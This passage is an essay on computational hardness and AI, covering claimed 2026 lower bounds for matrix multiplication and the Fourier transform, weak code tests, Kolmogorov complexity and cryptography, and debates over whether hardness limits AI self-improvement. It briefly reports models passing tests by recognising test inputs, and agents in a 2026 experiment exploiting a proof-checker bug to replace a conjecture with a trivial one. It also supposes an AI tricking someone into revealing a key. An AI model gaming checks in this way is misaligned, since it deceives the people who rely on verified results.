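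On 24 November, OpenAI claimed that no algorithm can multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the proof. A faster algorithm would let one keep shrinking certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, but a separate result in papers released the same day limits how small those networks can be.

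The claim also implies that, for every n, multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For 4 × 4 matrices that minimum is only 12, far below the 48 in AlphaEvolve's algorithm, so the claim still allows large improvements at small sizes.

The upper bound is well supported, but the lower bound still needs outside review. OpenAI has formalised the lower bound in Lean for algorithms that don't use division. This restriction matters little for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that, over infinite number systems, algorithms can avoid division without changing the exponent. As of 30 November, Maier knew of no independent run of the Lean check and no public assessment by a specialist. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) was especially surprised that an AI could prove any lower bound above 2, a task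 he had not expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

OpenAI also claimed on 24 November to have determined the minimum number of operations needed to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform of 1965, takes about N log N operations for N samples. According to *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026), the new minimum is about N√log N. It applies to linear circuits, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. For a million samples, log N is about 20 and √log N is about 4.5, so the new minimum would be about 4.5 times lower if the constant factors were equal. This claim also has a Lean proof, which one outsider has rebuilt and rechecked.

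It seems premature to suggest, as Root.cz does, that the two results could greatly affect AI training, mobile communications and medical imaging, depending on how efficiently programmers can implement them. The November matrix paper contains no faster algorithm, as the Russian technology site iXBT points out in *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that nobody had yet found a case where October's method was faster in practice. Cook's *Faster Fourier Transform* (2026) described an earlier OpenAI result on the Fourier transform as an improvement only in a very theoretical sense.

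A lower bound is a claim about all programs, so no amount of sampling can establish one. A searcher can find a better algorithm by testing candidates, but needs a proof to know that no better one exists.

### Large programs and weak tests

Language models now work on far larger programs than those early tests involved. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites a project in which AI translated Bun, a JavaScript tool with about 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It also cites an OpenAI project that found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. Both accounts come from the people who did the work.

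Translating a program into another language suits search because the old program can be used to check the new one. A developer can run both on the same input and compare the results. The developer can also translate and test parts of the program separately, as with the lock whose dials click. A new program has no such reference, so its developers have to write tests, which cover few of the possible inputs, since even a function of two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 of them.

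Wrong programs often pass the tests meant to catch them. In 2022, DeepMind researchers developing AlphaCode read a sample of programs that had passed all the tests in two popular problem collections, and found that about 30 per cent in one collection and 60 per cent in the other were wrong. In 2023, Jiawei Liu and colleagues added about 80 times as many tests to the Python problems that OpenAI had used for Codex, and GPT-4's score fell from 88.4 to 76.2 per cent. Some models have also passed tests by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

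Taking more samples doesn't solve this problem. Suppose one sample in 10,000 is correct and one in 1,000 is wrong but passes the tests. About ten of every eleven passing programs are then wrong, however many samples the searcher draws. Docking screens have the same weakness, and better tests would help more than a larger search.

Code can also pass its tests and still be unusable. In 2025, the research organisation METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests on 38 per cent of the tasks, but reviewers judged none of it ready to merge, because of missing documentation, inadequate tests or poor quality. Newer models are much stronger, so the 38 per cent is out of date, but the result shows how much a test suite can leave out.

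### The length of the shortest program

One task in this area appears to resemble guessing a random key, and it has an exact connection to cryptography. For a string x of n bits, let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps. A string of a million zeros has a very short program. A random string almost certainly does not, and a programmer can do little better than include the string itself in the program.

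In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass (2020) proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average, where t can be any polynomial at least slightly larger than n. "Mildly hard" means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gives the wrong value of K^t for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings, once n is large enough. The theorem doesn't show that either statement is true.

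The length of a string's shortest program is easy to estimate roughly. There are so few short programs that at most about one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself. An algorithm that always answers n, the length of the string, is therefore nearly right almost every time. Getting the last few bits right is hard.

To build a one-way function from the hardness of K^t, Liu and Pass define a function that takes a length ℓ and a string of bits. It runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, then outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Inverting it means finding a program of length ℓ that prints a given string. Anyone who could do this reliably could try every length, starting with the shortest, and the first that worked would be the string's K^t. The inverter might fail on some outputs, but random programs print each n-bit string at least as often as a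 uniform draw would, up to a factor that grows slowly with n, so it can't fail on too many strings.

The other direction uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one. Cryptographers can build such generators from any one-way function. The output always has a short program, the generator plus its seed, while a truly random string usually has none. An algorithm that computed K^t for every string would therefore break the generator.

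An algorithm that is correct on most strings might still fail on the generator's outputs, because these are rare. Liu and Pass avoid this with a generator whose output is only a few bits longer than its seed and keeps nearly all of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are common enough that an algorithm with a low error rate must get many of them right.

The theorem also holds if the algorithm must produce the shortest program as well as its length. Later work listed in *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) connects one-way functions to several related measures. The time limit is essential, as *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) emphasises. Without it, no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program for every string.

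Programmers rarely face this problem, because they usually don't want to compress random strings and they accept any program that works. A sorting program can be ten times longer than the shortest one and still be good. Allowing extra length helps a language model, because a longer program made of familiar parts can be far more probable than a short, obscure one. Extra length alone wouldn't help Levin search, which gives longer programs less time.

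A request for a program can still hide a random key, as a theorem can. If someone asks, without supplying the key, for a program that prints the contents of an AES-encrypted file, then as far as anyone knows the program has to contain the key, contain the text, or search for the key when it runs.

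## Whether computational hardness sets a ceiling on AI

Some critics of AI risk have concluded that computational hardness limits what any AI could do, including how far it could improve itself. Their case is strongest when they argue that hardness is a property of the problem and so applies to every solver, that designing a more intelligent machine is itself a hard problem, and that a superintelligent program may exist but be infeasible to find.

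### Hard problems and any possible solver

In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory, argues that fears of superintelligence rest on the word "intelligence", which has no technical definition, while hardness has one. A hardness result covers every possible algorithm, so it applies to an AI as much as to a person. His examples are finding the shortest tour of a list of cities, satisfying a logical formula, and packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. All three are NP-complete when posed as yes-or-no questions. Because such problems are common, Adams expects them to limit AI systems just as they limit people. He also proposes using hard problems to build deliberate barriers, as cryptographers do.

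Adams concedes that nobody has proved P ≠ NP. A more serious weakness in the argument is that NP-completeness concerns a problem's hardest instances, while a barrier needs problems that are hard on almost every instance. Cryptographers get such problems from functions that seem to be one-way on random inputs.

Computational hardness, even where it holds, stops only an attacker who tries to solve the problem. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency read protected data, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The agency intercepted computers in the post and planted bugs in them, stole private keys, and put backdoors into security software. An AI that cannot guess a 256-bit key might still trick someone into revealing it.

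### Naam's calculation

The novelist Ramez Naam argued in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014) that AI self-improvement would taper off. He compared it to chemistry, where exact calculations are infeasible for more than a few electrons and the fastest approximations, he wrote, take time proportional to the square of the problem's size. He supposed that the difficulty of designing minds might scale in the same way.

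His figures follow if the work needed to design a mind of intelligence I grows as I², and if a designer's output is proportional to its own intelligence. Suppose a team of intelligence 1 has built an AI of intelligence 2. The AI can do twice the team's work, so it can reach a level √2 times as high as the team did. In general,

I_next = 2√I.

The sequence runs 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching 4. The AI's first successor is about 40 per cent more intelligent than the AI, the second is 19 per cent more intelligent than the first, and no successor is more than twice as intelligent as the AI.

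In Naam's original post, the AI instead designed a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. That number appears to come from setting the successor's level at √2, which is 71 per cent of 2. But under that rule, a team of intelligence 1 could never have built an AI of intelligence 2. Gwern also objected that the AI could copy itself to get a successor 100 per cent as intelligent. The revised figures avoid both problems.

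The convergence still depends on the exponent and on fixed resources. If the work grows as I^k, the ceiling is 2^(k/(k−1)) times the team's intelligence. The last column shows the results when resources double with each generation.

| Exponent k | Ceiling with fixed resources | Long-run growth per generation if resources double |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2,048 | 1,024-fold |
| 1.5 | 8 | 4-fold |
| 2 | 4 | 2-fold |
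| 3 | 2.8 | 1.4-fold |

A ceiling can therefore be very high, and Gwern points out that self-improvement still matters if it eventually stops, as long as it stops well above human level. Gwern mainly objects to the assumption that resources are fixed. In a follow-up post, Naam allowed for hardware the AI designs for itself but left out the general growth of computing.

Naam's best evidence is Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, which in turn help design the next ones. The time between doublings has stayed roughly constant, so this loop has not sped up. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up this pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Returns to research effort therefore diminished, as Naam's model assumes, but chips kept improving exponentially for decades because the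 effort grew.

Research effort could grow much faster if AI systems did the research. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, running 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost would become possible in little more than a year. Part of this growth comes from spending, which rises about 2.5-fold a year and cannot keep rising at that rate indefinitely.

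Nobody has measured the exponent for designing minds. "Twice as intelligent" has no agreed meaning, so Adams's complaint about the word also applies to Naam's calculation. Chemistry is also a poor guide, because N there is the number of atoms or electrons, and some accurate methods that consider only nearby electrons now take time nearly proportional to N. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, compares the whole question to the Drake equation for alien civilisations, which multiplies several factors that nobody knows precisely.

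### The library of all programs

In *Monstret i Turings bibliotek*, a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Thore Husfeldt (2015) imagines a library that contains every possible program. He accepts that one of them is far more intelligent than any person, because evolution is unlikely to have produced the best possible problem solver, but he argues that we may never find it.

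In the programming language Lisp, a program that prints "Hello, world!" takes 23 characters. With 128 possible characters, there are 128^23, or 2^161, texts of that length. A computer that had checked a billion texts a second since the Big Bang would still not have checked every 13-character text. Evolution found a path to the human brain, but Husfeldt wrote that we don't know how to recognise that path or follow it efficiently. He thought machine learning was an unlikely route.

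Olle Häggström, a mathematician, replied that the library must have structure, since otherwise nobody could write useful programs. Programmers can also make large, deliberate jumps that evolution cannot. He saw no reason why the work of simulating a brain should grow exponentially with the brain's size, and expected it to grow in proportion to that size or to a low power of it.

Progress in machine learning has favoured Häggström's view. Training adjusts a network's numbers in small steps that reduce its errors, which amounts to following a slope through part of the library, and networks trained this way now write and translate very large programs. Nobody knows whether the slope continues to superintelligence. Husfeldt admits that he is staking the future of civilisation on the hardness of a problem he cannot define. He also cites the Exponential Time Hypothesis as a formal statement of such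 hardness. AI systems produced possible refutations of it in 2026, but even if these are correct, they hardly affect his argument, because the algorithms they contain are far too slow to use.

### Gwern's reconstruction

Gwern turns arguments of this kind into a chain of premises. Most tasks an intelligent agent faces belong to hard complexity classes. Agents can solve only small instances of them, so the best agent solves only slightly larger instances than its rivals. Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly greater rewards, which have small long-term effects. If all of these premises are true, AI will change little.

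The argument depends on every premise, so it fails if any one of them is false. Its failure would not prove that AI has no ceiling, and a premise that is false for one kind of task may still hold for another.

**Most tasks are hard.** Mathematicians can prove that a problem belongs to a hard class, but only evidence can show whether the instances people care about resemble the worst ones. Gwern notes that the proofs usually concern exact answers to every instance. An agent can often settle for an approximate answer, use a method that suits typical cases, or change the problem, as when a warehouse robot that sees poorly follows barcodes on the floor. Evidence from games, proteins and most practical logic formulas goes against the premise that most tasks are hard, while random keys and some random formulas support it.

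Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, argued that people who advance mathematics will never run out of work, because some mathematical problems are provably hard for computers. Gwern replies that chess and Go are hard in the same sense, and programs already beat every human player at them. The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 further weaken Myhrvold's argument.

How large an instance can be solved depends on the problem and on how good the answer must be. Nobody can find a random key of even 128 bits, but a planning program solved a satellite-scheduling problem with nearly 20 million logical variables in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to write out the formula. Gwern cites an exact shortest tour of 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest by 2007.

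**An agent's lead depends on the problem and the method.** If the work grows as 2^n, where n is the size of the problem, an agent with a thousand times as much computing power as another can handle an n only ten higher, say 60 instead of 50. If the work grows as n², its limit is 32 times higher. A better method can matter even more. If learned guidance cuts the work from 2^n to 2^(n/10), the limit rises from 50 to 500 with no extra computing power. Gwern quotes Scott Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly, as long as their rules of thumb were better than ours. Modern chess engines are an example of better methods, since most of their advantage over Deep Blue comes from better judgement rather than speed.

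The premise that slight advantages bring slight rewards can fail in contests, where a small advantage can win almost every match. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading chess engine in 2016. That gap gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Outside contests, the premise sometimes holds. In the AmpC drug screens, for example, potency grew far more slowly than the size of the library.

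The blog Noahpinion argues from economy-wide evidence that very capable AI has arrived and yet "the world remains much the same". This gives the premise some support, but it is too early to tell, because the strongest systems are new and businesses take years to reorganise around a technology.

Gwern disputes the assumption that small rewards stay small, arguing that advantages accumulate. An agent that gets each step of a hundred-step project right with probability 0.99 finishes without a mistake 37 per cent of the time. At 0.999 per step, it does so 90 per cent of the time. Software can also be copied, whereas a Go champion takes more than 15 years to train. The human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and although Gwern thinks each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, humans have transformed the planet. However, an advantage accumulates only while it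 lasts, and competitors may copy it. Estimating how long AI advantages last requires economic evidence, which complexity theory doesn't provide.

### Perfect chess and good approximations

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, agree that complexity limits would bind a superintelligence, but say these limits, though exact, may be "quite vacuous" in practice. For example, they say perfect play in chess or Go requires an exhaustive search that no computer could complete. A superintelligence therefore could not play provably perfect chess, but it could play extremely well with far less computation.

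The example slightly overstates what theory has established. Nobody has proved that solving ordinary chess takes an exhaustive search, and researchers solved checkers and Othello by examining only a tiny share of their positions. The practical point does not depend on such a proof, because programs already play superhuman chess without having solved the game.

According to Genewein and colleagues, a practical limit on AI would have to come from a problem that is hard to solve exactly and has no good approximation. Theorists know less about such problems, but they have some results. Johan Håstad proved in the late 1990s that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to satisfy noticeably more than seven-eighths of the clauses in every satisfiable 3-SAT formula. Assigning values at random already satisfies seven-eighths on average if each clause has three different variables.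 Håstad's theorem concerns the worst case, though, and solvers can still satisfy every clause of many industrial formulas.

Genewein and colleagues also argue that there may be no way to learn how good an approximation can be without finding it. They compare this with compression, where a program too short to reproduce a string exactly may still reproduce most of it, but no general method can calculate in advance how closely programs of each length will match. They therefore recommend forecasting AI capabilities mainly from measured trends, though such trends have sometimes failed to continue. If their argument is right, a long failure to find a good approximation is only weak evidence that none exists, and optimists cannot assume that one does.

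### Limits from data, experiments and prediction

An approximate answer does not help when only an exact one counts. A key with 127 of its 128 bits right decrypts nothing useful, and a proof with a false step is invalid. The difficulty of search does limit AI on such problems if they have no structure left to discover, as seems to be the case for random keys.

Where a problem has structure, an AI has to learn it from data or from practice with a verifier. Go programs and theorem provers can practise endlessly because a computer can check their results. Few other fields have such a verifier. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality human text will run out later this decade, although simulations and AI-written text might replace some of it. They imagine training a current model on the usual amount of text, all of it science from before Newton. They think it highly improbable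 that the model would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. More computing power would not make up for the missing data here.

A verifier must also be hard to fool. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one. Other agents soon copied the trick, while some tried to alert the organisers. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research would not be enough for superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes unreliable once people start optimising for it.

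Experiments take time however quickly an AI thinks. Suppose it takes five years to find a drug candidate and ten years to test it in people and win approval. Finding the candidate in a day would cut the total by only a third. Better predictions could help more by reducing how many candidates fail. If the share of candidates that succeed rose from 8 to 40 per cent, testing the same number would produce five times as many approved drugs, but each would still take ten years to test.

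Prediction has a separate limit in chaotic systems such as the weather, where small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten days. Even a proof that P equals NP, with a fast algorithm to match, would not speed up a clinical trial or supply a missing measurement. An agent can sometimes control a system instead of predicting it. Gwern cites a remark attributed to John von Neumann that we shall control the processes too unstable to predict. How well an AI could control them depends on what it can reach and change in the physical world.
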